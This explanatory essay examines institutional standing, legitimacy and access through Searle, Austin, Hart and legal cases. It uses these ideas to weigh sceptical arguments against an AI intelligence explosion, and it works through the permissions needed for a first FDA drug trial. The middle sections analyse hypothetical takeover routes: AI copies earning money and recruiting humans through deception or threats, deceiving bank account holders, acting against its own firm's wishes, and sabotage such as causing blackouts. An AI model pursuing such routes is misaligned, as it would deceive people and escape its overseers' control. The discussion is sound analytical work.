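# Institutional standing, legitimacy and access as conditions for acting in the world

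## What institutions confer on those who act

Institutional standing is a status that other people grant or recognise and that makes an act count. A judge has it when passing sentence, and a tenant has it when signing a lease. Someone without it can say or write the same words and usually change nothing. Philosophers and lawyers developed the main ideas in the twentieth century with human beings in mind, but the ideas now bear on a dispute about an intelligence explosion, a rapid growth in AI capability in which each generation of AI systems is better than the last at building its successor. Progress could then outpace what human researchers could manage alone. Some sceptics argue that a system could become very capable in this way and still be unable to borrow money or prescribe a drug, because those acts depend on how other people treat whoever attempts them.

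Physically identical signed leases can have different legal effects, depending on who signed them. For example, a landlord has signed a one-year lease on a flat, leaving a space for a tenant called Maria Okafor. If Okafor signs, she gains a right to live in the flat and a duty to pay the rent, and the landlord may not let it to anyone else that year. If an impostor with her stolen driving licence forges her signature perfectly, Okafor owes nothing, and the impostor may hold the keys but is not the tenant the lease describes. If a program acting on nobody's instructions has a plotter write the same signature, Okafor again owes nothing, and the program has no tenancy either, since software cannot at present hold one or owe rent. If Okafor had set up the program to sign for her, the lease would stand, and she would be the tenant.

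The English case *Shogun Finance Limited v Hudson*, which reached the House of Lords in 2003, closely resembles the impostor's. A man used a stolen driving licence to buy a car on credit in the name of a Mr Patel. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment, Mr Patel's credit score led to automatic acceptance. The finance company also compared the signatures on the licence and the agreement and evidently believed that they matched. The man left with a £22,250 car and its complete papers, and sold it to a Mr Hudson for £17,000. By three votes to two, the Lords held that the fraudster had never been the debtor under the written agreement, so he had no title to the car and could pass none to Hudson. The Lords had reached a similar result long before, in a case recounted in McKendrick's contract law textbook. A fraudster named Blenkarn had ordered goods by letter on the good name of Blenkiron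 & Co, and the Lords held that there was no contract.

### Status functions

The American philosopher John Searle built a general theory of such differences. In *Social Ontology*, Searle (2006) imagines a community that builds a wall around its dwellings. At first, the wall physically keeps people out. It slowly decays to a line of stones, but people still treat the line as a boundary they are not supposed to cross. The stones now keep people out only because people accept them as a boundary. Searle calls this a status function, meaning a function that a person or thing performs because others accept that it has a certain status.

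Searle gives the general form as "X counts as Y in context C". In the lease, X is the ink, Y is a tenant's signature, and C is the law of tenancy together with the landlord's open offer. The formula can be applied to its own results, so certain noises count as a sentence, the sentence as a promise, and the promise as a contract. Institutional facts are also connected to one another. Searle's money is in a bank account, where his employer put it, and he uses it to pay taxes and card debts, all of which are further institutional facts. An actor who lacks one status will therefore often be unable to get several others.

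Recognition has to be collective because an object's physical properties can't make it money. A twenty-dollar bill is money only because people accept it as money. The fact is still objective in the sense that one person can be wrong about it. Someone who privately decides that the bill is worthless is mistaken, and nobody can turn a sheet of paper into money by private conviction. On Searle's account, people accept a bundle of rights and duties, and without that acceptance "your power is not worth a damn". He holds that these rights and duties give people reasons to act regardless of what they want, so a landlord who would now prefer to let the flat to a cousin still has a reason to hand Okafor the keys.

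Critics have questioned Searle's use of the word "collective". *Institutions without actions* explains that he first modelled the acceptance of a status on joint actions such as pushing a car together, a quite different sort of act. In 2010 he changed the wording to "collective recognition", which The New York Review of Books describes as a general acceptance of certain rules and rights. The later version is easier to believe, because a landlord, a bank clerk and a judge can all recognise a lease without having a common project.

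### How an act can fail

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin had approached the same subject by studying speech. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), he pointed out that some sentences report nothing. To say "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" is to make a bet. Austin called such utterances performatives. They are neither true nor false, but they can go wrong, and he listed six conditions for their success. The table applies these conditions to the lease.

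| Austin's condition | In the lease | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| An accepted procedure exists | People recognise leases and a way of making them | Void |
| The persons and circumstances fit it | The signer is the tenant named, and the landlord has the flat to let | Void |
| The parties carry it out correctly | They sign the right document in the right form | Void |
| They carry it out completely | Both sign | Void |
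| They have the thoughts and intentions it calls for | The tenant means to pay | Hollow, but in force |
| They act accordingly afterwards | The tenant pays | Hollow, but in force |

Austin called a void act a misfire and a hollow one an abuse. It is a misfire when a purser conducts a wedding that only the captain may conduct, or when a passer-by smashes the bottle on a new ship and names it the *Mr. Stalin*. A man who promises without intending to keep his word abuses the procedure, but he has still promised. Austin's conditions also cover wordless acts, such as betting by putting a coin in a machine.

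The program's signature fails for the same reason as the impostor's, which is that the signer is the wrong party. A better grasp of tenancy law would not fix this. People often object instead that a program cannot mean what it signs, but if Austin's scheme extends to programs, that defect is less serious, because an act without the intention behind it still takes effect. A speaker also cannot supply the accepted procedure alone. If one castaway on a desert island orders another to pick up wood, the other can answer that nobody there is entitled to give orders, whereas a captain aboard ship would have the authority to give the same order.

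### Legal powers

Lawyers describe the same ability as a legal power. In the classic analysis, which the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld published in 1913, a person has a legal power when their choice controls whether some legal relation changes. Suppose A posts B an offer to sell land worth $15,000 for $10,000. Once the letter arrives, B can bind them both by posting an acceptance. Hohfeld estimated that this power was worth about $5,000 to B, even though B does not yet own the land. Every legal power can change someone's legal position, in this case A's.

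Hohfeld also distinguished a legal power from the physical ability to use it and from permission to use it. An owner who has promised Y never to sell to Z can still make a valid sale to Z, but wrongs Y by doing so. The impostor in the flat, by contrast, is physically able to sign but has no legal power to exercise.

In "The Variety of Laws", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished rules that impose duties, as criminal law does, from rules that offer facilities, such as a way to make a will. Under the English Wills Act of 1837, a will needs two witnesses. Someone who uses only one commits no offence, but the will has no legal effect.

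Hart rejected some jurists' view that nullity is a kind of punishment. He argued that a rule against assault is still intelligible without its penalty, but the rule that a will needs witnesses is no longer a rule if an unwitnessed will is valid, just as football would have no scoring rule if a ball that missed the posts still scored. So someone can risk a penalty and go ahead, but can't accept nullity and still make a valid will.

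### Where the authority comes from

Austin's conditions require the right person to speak, but leave open what makes someone the right person. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu treated this question as central. In *Language and Symbolic Power* (1991), he argues that authority "comes to language from outside", and illustrates this with the skeptron, the staff that a speaker in Homer receives before addressing the assembly. A spokesperson's words have force because a group has delegated its accumulated authority to that person. Bourdieu is a little unfair to Austin, whose condition about persons is already social. But he adds that a rite can meet every formal condition and still fail if the audience has stopped believing in it.

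Bourdieu's evidence is a set of complaints from French Catholics about the new liturgy, taken from a 1972 book. Priests were saying mass in people's homes and letting lay people hand round the wafers. One complainant had fetched a priest for a dying neighbour. He came without communion, gave the last rites and kissed her, and the complainant dismissed the kiss as paternalism. These priests held their office throughout. Bourdieu calls the episode a quasi-experimental verification, but this overstates the evidence, because we learn little from the complainants about how the rest of the parish felt. The complaints are good evidence only that office-holders can lose their audience while keeping their office.

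The philosopher Judith Butler objected that Bourdieu underestimates the authority that people without an office can have. *Resisting with Authority* reports Butler's argument that Rosa Parks resisted with authority in Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955, though no institution had authorised her. Bourdieu did have an account of "heretical" speech. In a passage that Provenzano quotes, he looks for its force in the interplay between the language and the dispositions of the group, not in the words or the speaker's charisma. If he is right, even unofficial authority comes from other people, and Butler's example suggests that they can grant it before any institution does.

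### Standing, access and legitimacy

Bourdieu's priests had standing but lacked legitimacy. Legitimacy is people's belief that someone has the right to direct them, which leads them to comply without being paid or forced each time. A third condition is access, which an actor has when others let it into a place, system, market or relationship where it can do the act.

Standing, legitimacy and access can each occur without the others. The man in *Shogun* had only access. He passed the credit check and drove away with the car, but he was not a party to the agreement and nobody thought he had a right to direct them. An exiled politician who holds no office and cannot enter the country may have legitimacy alone, if supporters at home follow the politician's instructions. If a court appoints a liquidator to wind up a company, and the staff lock the doors and ignore every instruction, the liquidator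 has only standing until the bailiffs arrive.

Standing also depends on who recognises it. Searle takes an example from the economist Hernando de Soto, who found that many people in countries such as Egypt own land without title deeds. Their neighbours accept them as the owners, but they cannot borrow against the land because the wider society requires official proof for that. A claim that an actor "has standing" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies with whom.

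### Void acts and merely illegal acts

How much a lack of standing matters depends on the act. Searle contrasts a surgeon's licence, which permits the surgeon to do what they could physically do anyway, with money, which cannot buy anything until people accept it. Similarly, a judgment, a marriage or a sale of land is itself a change in people's rights, and without standing that change normally does not happen. Removing an appendix or building a machine is a physical change, which a person can bring about without standing, although an unlicensed surgeon may go to prison for it.

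Most occupations mix the two kinds of act, so it is better to classify individual steps than whole occupations. In medicine, for example, a diagnosis can be correct whoever makes it, but a prescription works by getting a pharmacist to hand over a drug, and a pharmacist who knows the signature is invalid has reason to refuse.

An act done without authority is not always void. Hart notes that when an English county court made an order about land above its limit, then £100 in annual value, the order stood until a higher court quashed it, because public order required this. A marriage performed by Austin's purser might be valid in Australia. Under section 48 of the *Marriage Act 1961*, a marriage is not invalid merely because the person solemnising it lacked authority, subject to a condition. The same Act makes it an offence for an unauthorised person to solemnise a marriage, so a celebrant can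 commit a crime by performing a ceremony that validly marries the couple.

A recent American case shows how long a defective official act can remain in effect before anyone undoes it. On 25 September 2025, a grand jury in Virginia indicted James Comey, the former director of the FBI. According to the court's opinion on FindLaw, Lindsey Halligan was the only prosecutor who took part in presenting the case, and only she signed the indictment. In November, Judge Cameron McGowan Currie ruled that Halligan's appointment was invalid. The Congressional Research Service's *Court Says Interim U.S. Attorney was Unlawfully Appointed* explains that the judge read the statute as allowing the Attorney General a single 120-day appointment, and that period had already run out.

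Comey had faced a criminal case that rested on one unauthorised signature for about two months when Currie dismissed the indictment. Currie also dismissed an indictment that Halligan had obtained against Letitia James, the attorney general of New York. Prosecutors could seek a new indictment of James. In Comey's case, the ABA Journal reported, Currie suggested that the five-year time limit had expired, because an invalid indictment does not pause it. Bloomberg Government's *Justice Department Appeals Dismissal of James, Comey Indictments* reports that the government appealed after two more grand juries had declined to charge James.

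The sceptics' argument is therefore strongest where the predicted result is itself a change in rights, such as owning a building or winning a lawsuit, because skill cannot replace recognition in those cases. Where the result is physical, a lack of standing makes it harder and slower to achieve, for example because suppliers refuse to deal with the actor or the police investigate. An actor that needs only a short-lived effect, such as the use of a car for an afternoon, may not need a legally valid act at all.

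## The argument that intelligence cannot supply its own standing, and the replies

A brilliant law graduate cannot represent a client in court until the profession admits her, and studying harder the night before will not bring the ceremony forward. The sceptics of an intelligence explosion put an AI system in her position with respect to almost everything worth doing. Assembled from several writers, their argument has three premises:

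1. Acts with large consequences, such as buying a power station or running a drug trial, need standing.
2. Standing depends on recognition by other people and their institutions.
3. Computation alone cannot produce that recognition.

It follows that an AI system, however capable, needs other people's cooperation to do such things. The stronger conclusion, that there will be no intelligence explosion, does not follow unless building better AI also depends on such acts, and people either refuse to cooperate or cooperate too slowly. An AI system might need a bank's cooperation to borrow money, for example, but the bank might agree within an hour.

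### Where the argument comes from

Part of the background is research on how groups think. For *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied navigation aboard a US Navy ship. Sailors on either side of the ship sighted landmarks and called in the bearings. Another sailor recorded them, and a plotter drew them as lines that crossed at the ship's position on a chart. Nobody did the whole calculation, and the makers of the chart and instruments had done much of it years before. Hutchins concluded that the crew and its equipment together did the navigating. The sailors had standing, in the form of ranks and assigned duties, but Hutchins was explaining how a group computes, and a skilled person without standing could have drawn the same lines.

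Barack and Jaegle (2022) make a similar argument in *Extended Intelligence*. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that it belongs to an agent together with its context, because changing the context will generally change the agent's performance. The context may include other agents, language and technology.

François Chollet, creator of the deep-learning library Keras, had already used this kind of reasoning against the intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes the essay at length in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Chollet argued that a clever human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape", and that people with exceptional IQs do not gain exceptional control over their circumstances. He held that most human intelligence is stored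 outside our brains, in books, computers and science. He also called software "just one cog in a bigger process" and argued that if one part improves quickly, the other parts become bottlenecks.

In these passages, Chollet discusses tools and culture, not whether anyone would recognise an AI system as entitled to act. Many of his objections would not apply to a system that could use every library and laboratory on Earth, but that system would still lack the legal standing to sign a lease.

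Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closer to the question of standing in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate an AI system's capability from its power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". They expect capabilities to increase indefinitely, and want to prevent capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. Much of their discussion of power is also about tools, since they think modern humans can do more than their ancestors because of better technology and knowledge. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", the ability to solve problems using artefacts.

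But Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a system would have to prove reliable in minor roles before it was "granted access to consequential decisions". Their discussion of self-driving cars includes a case where standing mattered separately from ability. They think Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo in large part because its licence was revoked. The revocation presumably did not change how well Cruise's cars drove.

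In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on an AI system's power "are (and should be) external" to the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They therefore do not expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In a footnote, they add that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved. They also describe their view as a prescription as much as a prediction. The words "and should be" are thus a concession of sorts, because a limit that people maintain by choice will last only as long as they keep choosing it.

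The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the point about standing most plainly in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). He writes that power comes more from "having the authority and trust to get lots of people to collaborate with you" than from clever scheming. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate and that government gives him authority. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty. However, Patel does not conclude that AI will stay weak. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways". Chollet does draw the strong conclusion, but from premises that are not about standing.

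### Yudkowsky's answer to Chollet

Yudkowsky replied to Chollet almost sentence by sentence. Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered that the actual world is orderly, so a method that learns from regularities can succeed across a huge range of problems. After a coin has come up heads a thousand times in a row, it is sensible to bet on heads. People can work on the Moon, although humans did not evolve there, because what they learned on Earth still mostly holds.

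Yudkowsky objected to the argument from people with high IQs on the grounds that human brains are all close copies of one design. The smartest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but that is no evidence about whether humans can. He also cited Go, where human skill had accumulated over many generations of players and recorded games. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started without any of that and surpassed it after three days of playing against itself.

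AlphaGo Zero is good evidence against the claim that a mind must absorb a culture before it can outdo it, but it is poor evidence about standing, because the rules of Go determine who has won and a program playing against itself needs no counterparty to accept its moves. Yudkowsky also asks, rhetorically, whether an advanced AI could not "eat the stock market". This example assumes standing without saying so, because brokers open accounts for people and companies, and someone has to hold the account however good the predictions are.

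The comparison with chimpanzees is harder to dismiss. Humans did not ask chimpanzees for recognition before taking over most of their habitat. But humans could trade and make promises among themselves, and they rarely wanted anything a chimpanzee could grant. A large population of AI systems might similarly recognise one another's offices and contracts. They would still need human banks and land registries to honour those arrangements before they could use them to buy a building, unless they took it by force, as conquerors have.

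In his reply, Yudkowsky grants that any mind needs some experience of a new problem, but denies that it must therefore need a lot, or need it for long enough to slow things down much. Similarly, an AI system may need some recognition from people, but we cannot tell from this alone whether gaining enough would take ten minutes or ten years.

Other writers accept that intelligence depends on its surroundings without becoming sceptics. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) attributes human power to cognitive abilities used within an inherited culture and technology, but notes that artificial systems need not share the brain's limits on size, speed and energy. *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, agrees with Chollet that individuals have seldom changed history through intelligence alone, and cites the sad life of the prodigy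 William James Sidis. But Barak thinks scientific progress has been accelerating because scientists use its results to make more progress. A large and fast enough simulated population of average people would speed up discovery too.

### Earning money and recruiting people

An AI system that lacks standing might pay someone who has it. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) includes economic productivity and social manipulation among the abilities that could let an AI system gain power over the world. Holden Karnofsky's argument in "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined" (2022) doesn't depend on superhuman genius. He estimates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That many copies could earn money and recruit human allies, through honest promises as well as deception and threats.

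Neither argument requires the AI system to have standing of its own. A courier delivers a parcel because someone has paid, without considering whether the sender has a right to direct couriers, and drives on the courier's own licence. The premise that computation alone cannot produce recognition is still true, but now mostly because of the word "alone". Computation can produce work that people will pay for, and an AI system can use the money to hire people whom others already recognise.

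Money also raises a question of standing, because somebody has to hold it. Banks want to know who their customers are, so an AI system without a bank account must persuade or deceive an account holder into helping before it can pay anyone else in the ordinary way. The first human helper is therefore much more valuable than the hundredth. Cryptocurrency weakens this argument, since anyone with the key can spend the coins, but most landlords prefer other forms of payment.

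The argument also depends on how persuasive AI can become. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They noted that in one well-known set of tests, being persuaded cost the subjects at most a small sum, such as a £20 bonus, and sometimes nothing. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that there is no reason the limit on persuasion should be the level of the best humans seen so far.

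Recruitment mostly does not depend on who is right about this. Paid work usually is, or at least seems to be, in the worker's interest, and human fraudsters of modest ability find accomplices. If Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is correct, we would be protected mainly against schemes that require people to do something obviously ruinous to themselves.

### AI systems that already work inside firms

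An AI system may not have to find its first helper, because companies and governments already use AI. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. A hospital that wanted a tool for predicting sepsis used to hold long meetings, sign a contract and train its staff, but now a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask whether anything is missing. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own latest models.

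If a licensed doctor follows a chatbot's advice and signs a prescription, the prescription is valid and the pharmacist will fill it. The chatbot has then affected what the patient takes, even though it has no licence and nobody has recognised it as having any standing.

Narayanan and Kapoor read the evidence on doctors differently. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors also reported using AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. The 76% and the 12% probably reflect different questions put to different doctors, and both are now old. Neither figure measures how often AI's answer changed a doctor's decision, which is what we would need to know.

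A doctor lends an AI system nearly all of her authority if she signs whatever appears on the screen, but very little if she checks each suggestion and rejects the bad ones. *AI as Normal Technology* helps the other side here by warning that where a human must approve every decision, the human often ends up approving without checking, or a less careful competitor wins the business. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer auditing, monitoring and restricted access, but those measures limit borrowed authority only if somebody acts on what they reveal.

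This reply works best when the firm wants the result. A drug company that wants a new medicine already has bank accounts, lawyers and a relationship with the regulator, and its AI system can rely on all of them. An AI system pursuing an aim that the company would reject has the same resources only until someone notices. "AI will do X by 2030" therefore often covers two claims, that a firm will use AI to do X and that an AI system will do X against the firm's wishes, and the first is considerably easier to believe.

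Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, complain that speculative writers treat advanced AI as something that will dissolve human institutions. This objection doesn't undermine the reply about firms, which assumes that institutions carry on as usual. It is stronger against the AI Futures Project's further claim that AI companies could use superintelligence to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. That may happen, but the group offers little evidence about how long it would take.

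### Acts that need no one's permission

The premise that consequential acts require standing is false as a universal claim, because physical changes do not require it. A burglar can break into a house, and software can break into a computer, without any standing.

Yudkowsky extended the point well beyond burglary. He imagined an AI system that could design proteins to order and so build its own biological machinery, and asked in what sense it would still depend on most of the human economy. But a laboratory would have to make the first molecules, and someone would have to supply that laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor want to put the defence against biological weapons at this point, where suppliers can screen what people buy. If the machinery could then copy itself, later refusals by suppliers would matter little, but this depends on a forecast about technology. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human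 Disempowerment*, similarly concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require extremely strong AI empowerment, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

Less exotic harms do not depend on the forecast. Wrecking something usually takes fewer willing people than running it. An intruder can cause a blackout without the consent of anyone at the electricity company, whereas keeping the lights on for a year takes engineers, fuel contracts and customers who pay their bills. The sceptics' first premise is therefore a fairly good reason to question a prediction that an AI system will run a national grid, but a poor one for dismissing a prediction of sabotage.

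### Price, speed and reliability

The remaining premise, that standing depends on recognition by others, is true almost by definition. But recognition can happen without anyone thinking about it, as with the automatic credit approval in *Shogun*. If a fixed rule decides, an actor that satisfies it may be recognized within seconds. In practice, the two sides disagree about how long cooperation takes to get, what it costs and how often it fails, all of which can be estimated for a particular act.

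Take speed first. Suppose that a share *w* of a project's time goes on waiting for other people, and that AI makes everything else *k* times faster. If no waiting overlaps with other work, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*) / *k*)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If a project takes 100 weeks, 20 of them spent waiting for permits and signatures, making all the other work a thousand times faster would cut the total to about 20.1 weeks, roughly a fivefold gain. Speeding up that work another thousandfold would save less than a day, while halving the wait would bring the project down to about ten weeks.

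Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, but had to run their experiments on ordinary computers, progress might be 50 times faster. In the formula, this implies a *w* of about 2%. His researchers were waiting for computers rather than for people, but the arithmetic is the same. Someone who expects an AI system to speed up hospital building by a similar factor has to believe that only about 2% of the time is spent waiting for planners, inspectors and lenders, or that the system would find a way to shorten those waits. Yudkowsky believes that smart agents often get round bottlenecks, and cites the continued growth of the world economy as evidence. That growth shows that people get round bottlenecks eventually, but a forecast with a date also needs evidence of how soon they do.

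Past delays may also be a poor guide to future ones. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, AI is not therefore continuous with earlier technologies. An estimate of *w* should therefore include a reason to think that the people causing the delay will keep behaving as they do now.

The price depends heavily on whether the request is honest. Suppose an engineer charges $5,000 to review and sign a design, a trivial sum on a $10 million project. If the request is improper and signing carries a 10% chance of losing a licence worth $1.5 million in future earnings, the engineer would want at least another $150,000 to break even, and many engineers would refuse at any price. These figures are invented, but a judge could replace them with real fees, salaries and rates of detection.

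Reliability can change the answer most. If a plan needs five people in turn to agree, and each does so 70% of the time, all five will agree only 17% of the time. If the planner can ask up to three people at each step, the chance of success rises to 87%. If each person who refuses also has a 10% chance of reporting the plan and ending it, the chance of success falls to 73%. These figures assume that refusals are independent. But if every bank uses the same identity check, an actor that fails it at one bank will also fail it at the next two.

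## Listing the permissions an action needs and finding the slowest

A forecast such as "AI will cure heart failure by 2030" combines dozens of acts, and different people control each of them. It is much easier to judge once someone has written the acts down. This takes five steps:

1. Name the act, including who performs it, where, and what event would count as success.
2. List every permission, contract and human role it needs.
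3. For each item, record who grants it, who may hold it, how long it takes, whether the holder can lend it, and what happens if the actor goes ahead without it.
4. Work out which items have to wait for others, and find the longest chain.
5. Estimate how much of that chain consists of thinking, which is the part that better AI shortens most directly.

The permissions needed depend on exactly which act is meant. "Developing a drug" could mean designing a molecule, giving it to a patient or selling it in pharmacies. Designing it needs hardly any permission, while selling it usually comes after trials in hundreds or thousands of people. Suppose an AI system has designed a pill for heart disease, and the act is a first patient in the United States swallowing it in a clinical trial.

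### What a first human trial needs

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates American drug trials, and nobody may start testing an unapproved drug in people until an investigational new drug application (IND) has taken effect. The federal rules, in eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, divide responsibility between a sponsor and an investigator. The sponsor initiates the trial and is responsible for it, and may be an individual, a company, a university or another organisation. The investigator directs how the drug is given and must be an individual. An AI system cannot currently be either, but the company that runs it can be the sponsor and find an investigator.

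*Assessment of North American Clinical Research Site Performance* (Goyal, Schibler and colleagues, 2021) measured how long hospitals and clinics took to join nine large heart trials that began enrolling between 2004 and 2012. The table uses its medians for the ethics board and the trial site. The 30 days for the FDA application come from the regulations. The other times are rough guesses for a small new company, and a judge should replace them with quotes from real firms.

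| Item | Who grants it | Who may hold it | Time | Can the holder lend it? | If the actor skips it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor company | A state registers it | Its owners | Days | Yes, an existing firm can adopt the project | Some other sponsor has to apply |
| Bank account | A bank, after checking who the customer is | A person or company | Days to weeks | The sponsor can pay the project's bills | Suppliers refuse to start |
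| Manufacturer | The manufacturer, by contract | A firm with suitable equipment and controls | Months | Yes, some firms make drugs for others | There is no pill |
| Insurance | An insurer | The sponsor | Weeks | Sometimes, under an existing policy | Hospitals may refuse to sign |
| FDA application | FDA | The sponsor | 30 days from receipt | Yes, by taking on the project as sponsor | The trial is illegal |
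| Ethics board approval | A board of at least five people | The study, at a given site | 132 days, including other site paperwork | One board can cover many sites | The trial is illegal |
| Physician-investigator | The sponsor chooses, and FDA can object | A qualified individual | Days to months | Only in part, to assistants under supervision | FDA can block the trial |
| Trial site | A hospital or clinic, by contract | The sponsor | 143 days | A contractor can supply a network of sites | Nobody can treat the patients |

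Most of these items are private agreements. A hospital or an insurer can turn the company down without giving a reason, and the company's only remedy is to ask another one.

FDA gives its own permission by not objecting. The IND takes effect 30 days after FDA receives it unless officials impose a clinical hold, which they can do by telephone. They may do so, for example, if the risk to patients is unreasonable or the investigators lack the right training. FDA is supposed to answer the sponsor's complete response to a hold within 30 days, but the trial stays on hold until it does, even if it misses the deadline.

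A sponsor can easily pass on its duties. Under eCFR, it may transfer any or all of them in writing to a contract research organisation, a firm that runs trials for others, which then answers to FDA for the duties it takes on. The investigator's duties are harder to transfer, because the investigator signs a promise to conduct or supervise the trial personally. Applied Clinical Trials' *Investigators and Sites Answers Questions About Good Clinical Practice* reports FDA staff as saying that a non-physician could technically lead a trial, but that they usually found a physician on the team to handle the medical work. If an investigator resigns, the sponsor can replace them quickly, because the new investigator may start once added to the study and FDA need only be notified within 30 days.

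A sponsor could get past the first 30 days by lying on the application, but the FDA can terminate the IND over an untrue statement of an important fact. The sponsor would then have to end every trial under the IND and recall or dispose of the unused drug.

### The critical path

The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, and it sets the shortest time in which a project can finish. People often overestimate that time by adding up steps that run in parallel. At the sites that Goyal and colleagues studied, site approval took a median of 132 days and the contract 143, but the median site was ready to enrol patients after 171 days rather than 275, because staff worked on both at once. *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* describes a similar pattern at four American children's hospitals. Negotiating the trial agreement took 41 weeks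 on average and the budget 36, yet only 64 weeks passed between first contact and first enrolment.

The slowest permission also differed from site to site. About half of the heart-trial sites finished the contract first and then waited a median of 30 more days for ethics approval, while those that got approval first waited 46 more days for the contract. Instant ethics approval would therefore not have helped the many sites where the contract came last.

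Steps that could overlap do not always do so. HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), the US health department's plan for speeding up early trials, reports that some ethics boards wait for the IND to take effect before reviewing a study. Ratnayake, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of delayed study startup on accrual in cancer studies*, describe a cancer centre in Kansas where several committees review a proposal in turn. Early-phase trials there took a median of 182.5 working days to open, or nearly nine months.

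These figures give a rough schedule for the heart pill. According to HHS, companies apply to FDA an average of 380 days after requesting an advisory meeting with the agency, though the range is almost 700 days. In that time the company typically makes the drug, tests it on animals and writes everything up. FDA then has 30 days to review the application. If the heart trials are a fair guide, sites take 171 days to open and another 66 to enrol a first patient.

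| When the company approaches the hospitals | Days to the first patient |
|---|---|
| After FDA's 30 days have run out | 380 + 30 + 171 + 66 = 647 |
| On the day it applies to FDA | 380 + 171 + 66 = 617 |
| About 20 weeks before it applies | 380 + 30 + 66 = 476 |

If the company approaches hospitals on the day it applies, FDA's review is no longer on the critical path, so an instant decision would save no time. Approaching them 20 weeks earlier saves 141 days without anyone working faster. This saving is optimistic because the hospitals would need a final study plan while the animal tests might still be running. The totals are also approximate, since they combine an average with medians from much larger and later-stage trials, and the medians of separate stages don't add up exactly to the median of the whole. The heart trials' measured median from study plan to first patient was 255 days,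 a little more than the 237 days given by adding 171 and 66.

FDA has begun to work on the longer parts of the chain. In a pilot programme that took applications until 30 October 2026, FDA offers to review parts of an IND as companies complete them, and encourages ethics review and site preparation at the same time. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus*, the pilot is more about what happens before the 30-day review than about the review itself.

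A company could also choose faster hospitals. The fastest tenth of the heart-trial sites took a median of 106 days to go from study plan to first patient. But a company would have to identify such sites in advance, which Goyal and colleagues did only afterwards.

### How much faster thinking helps

Amdahl's law can also give a project's speed-up, S, in terms of *p*, the share of elapsed time that thinking takes, and *s*, how many times faster thinking becomes:

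S = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

If thinking takes 30 of a project's 100 weeks, thinking ten times faster cuts those 30 weeks to three. The project then takes 73 weeks, so it is 1.37 times faster. Infinitely fast thinking would leave 70 weeks, making the project 1.43 times faster. If thinking took 90 of the 100 weeks, thinking ten times faster would make the project 5.3 times faster, and infinitely fast thinking would make it ten times faster.

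The share has to be of elapsed time on the critical path, which can differ greatly from the share of working hours. Suppose scientists spend ten weeks writing the study plan while a 13-week animal study runs. An AI system that writes the plan in a minute saves ten weeks of salaries, but the patient still can't take the pill until the animal study ends.

To calculate *p* for the 617-day schedule, we need to know how many of the 380 preparatory days are spent on thinking that delays everything else, but nobody has published that figure. If it is 120, *p* is about 19%. Thinking ten times faster would then save 108 days, making the project 1.21 times faster, and infinitely fast thinking would save 120 days.

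The formula's main weakness as a limit on what intelligence can do is that it assumes a fixed list of steps. A cleverer planner might see that some are unnecessary. HHS blames much of the delay before an application on companies that misunderstand what FDA needs and run extra studies to be safe. Some submit more than six months of data on whether the drug stays stable in storage, when the data need only cover the length of the first trial. FDA estimates that companies could save 6 to 12 months by producing only what an early trial requires. The agency is promoting its own reform, so its estimate may be generous, but even six months is more than infinitely fast thinking would save in the example above. An AI system that had read the rules carefully could find some of these savings without any change in the law.

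### Institutional and physical delay

We can separate institutional delay from physical delay by supposing that everyone whose agreement the project needs gives it this morning. The contracts and the ethics review would then take no time, but the manufacturer would still have to make the pill, and researchers would still have to dose the animals and wait to see whether their livers failed. A later trial of whether the pill prevents heart attacks over two years would still take at least two years.

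Some waits have more than one cause. The 66 days between a trial site's opening and its first patient depend partly on when someone with the right illness arrives, but also on how strict the entry rules are and whether busy doctors mention the trial. HHS cites a study in which fewer than 5% of cancer patients received treatment in a trial, although more than 70% were willing to take part.

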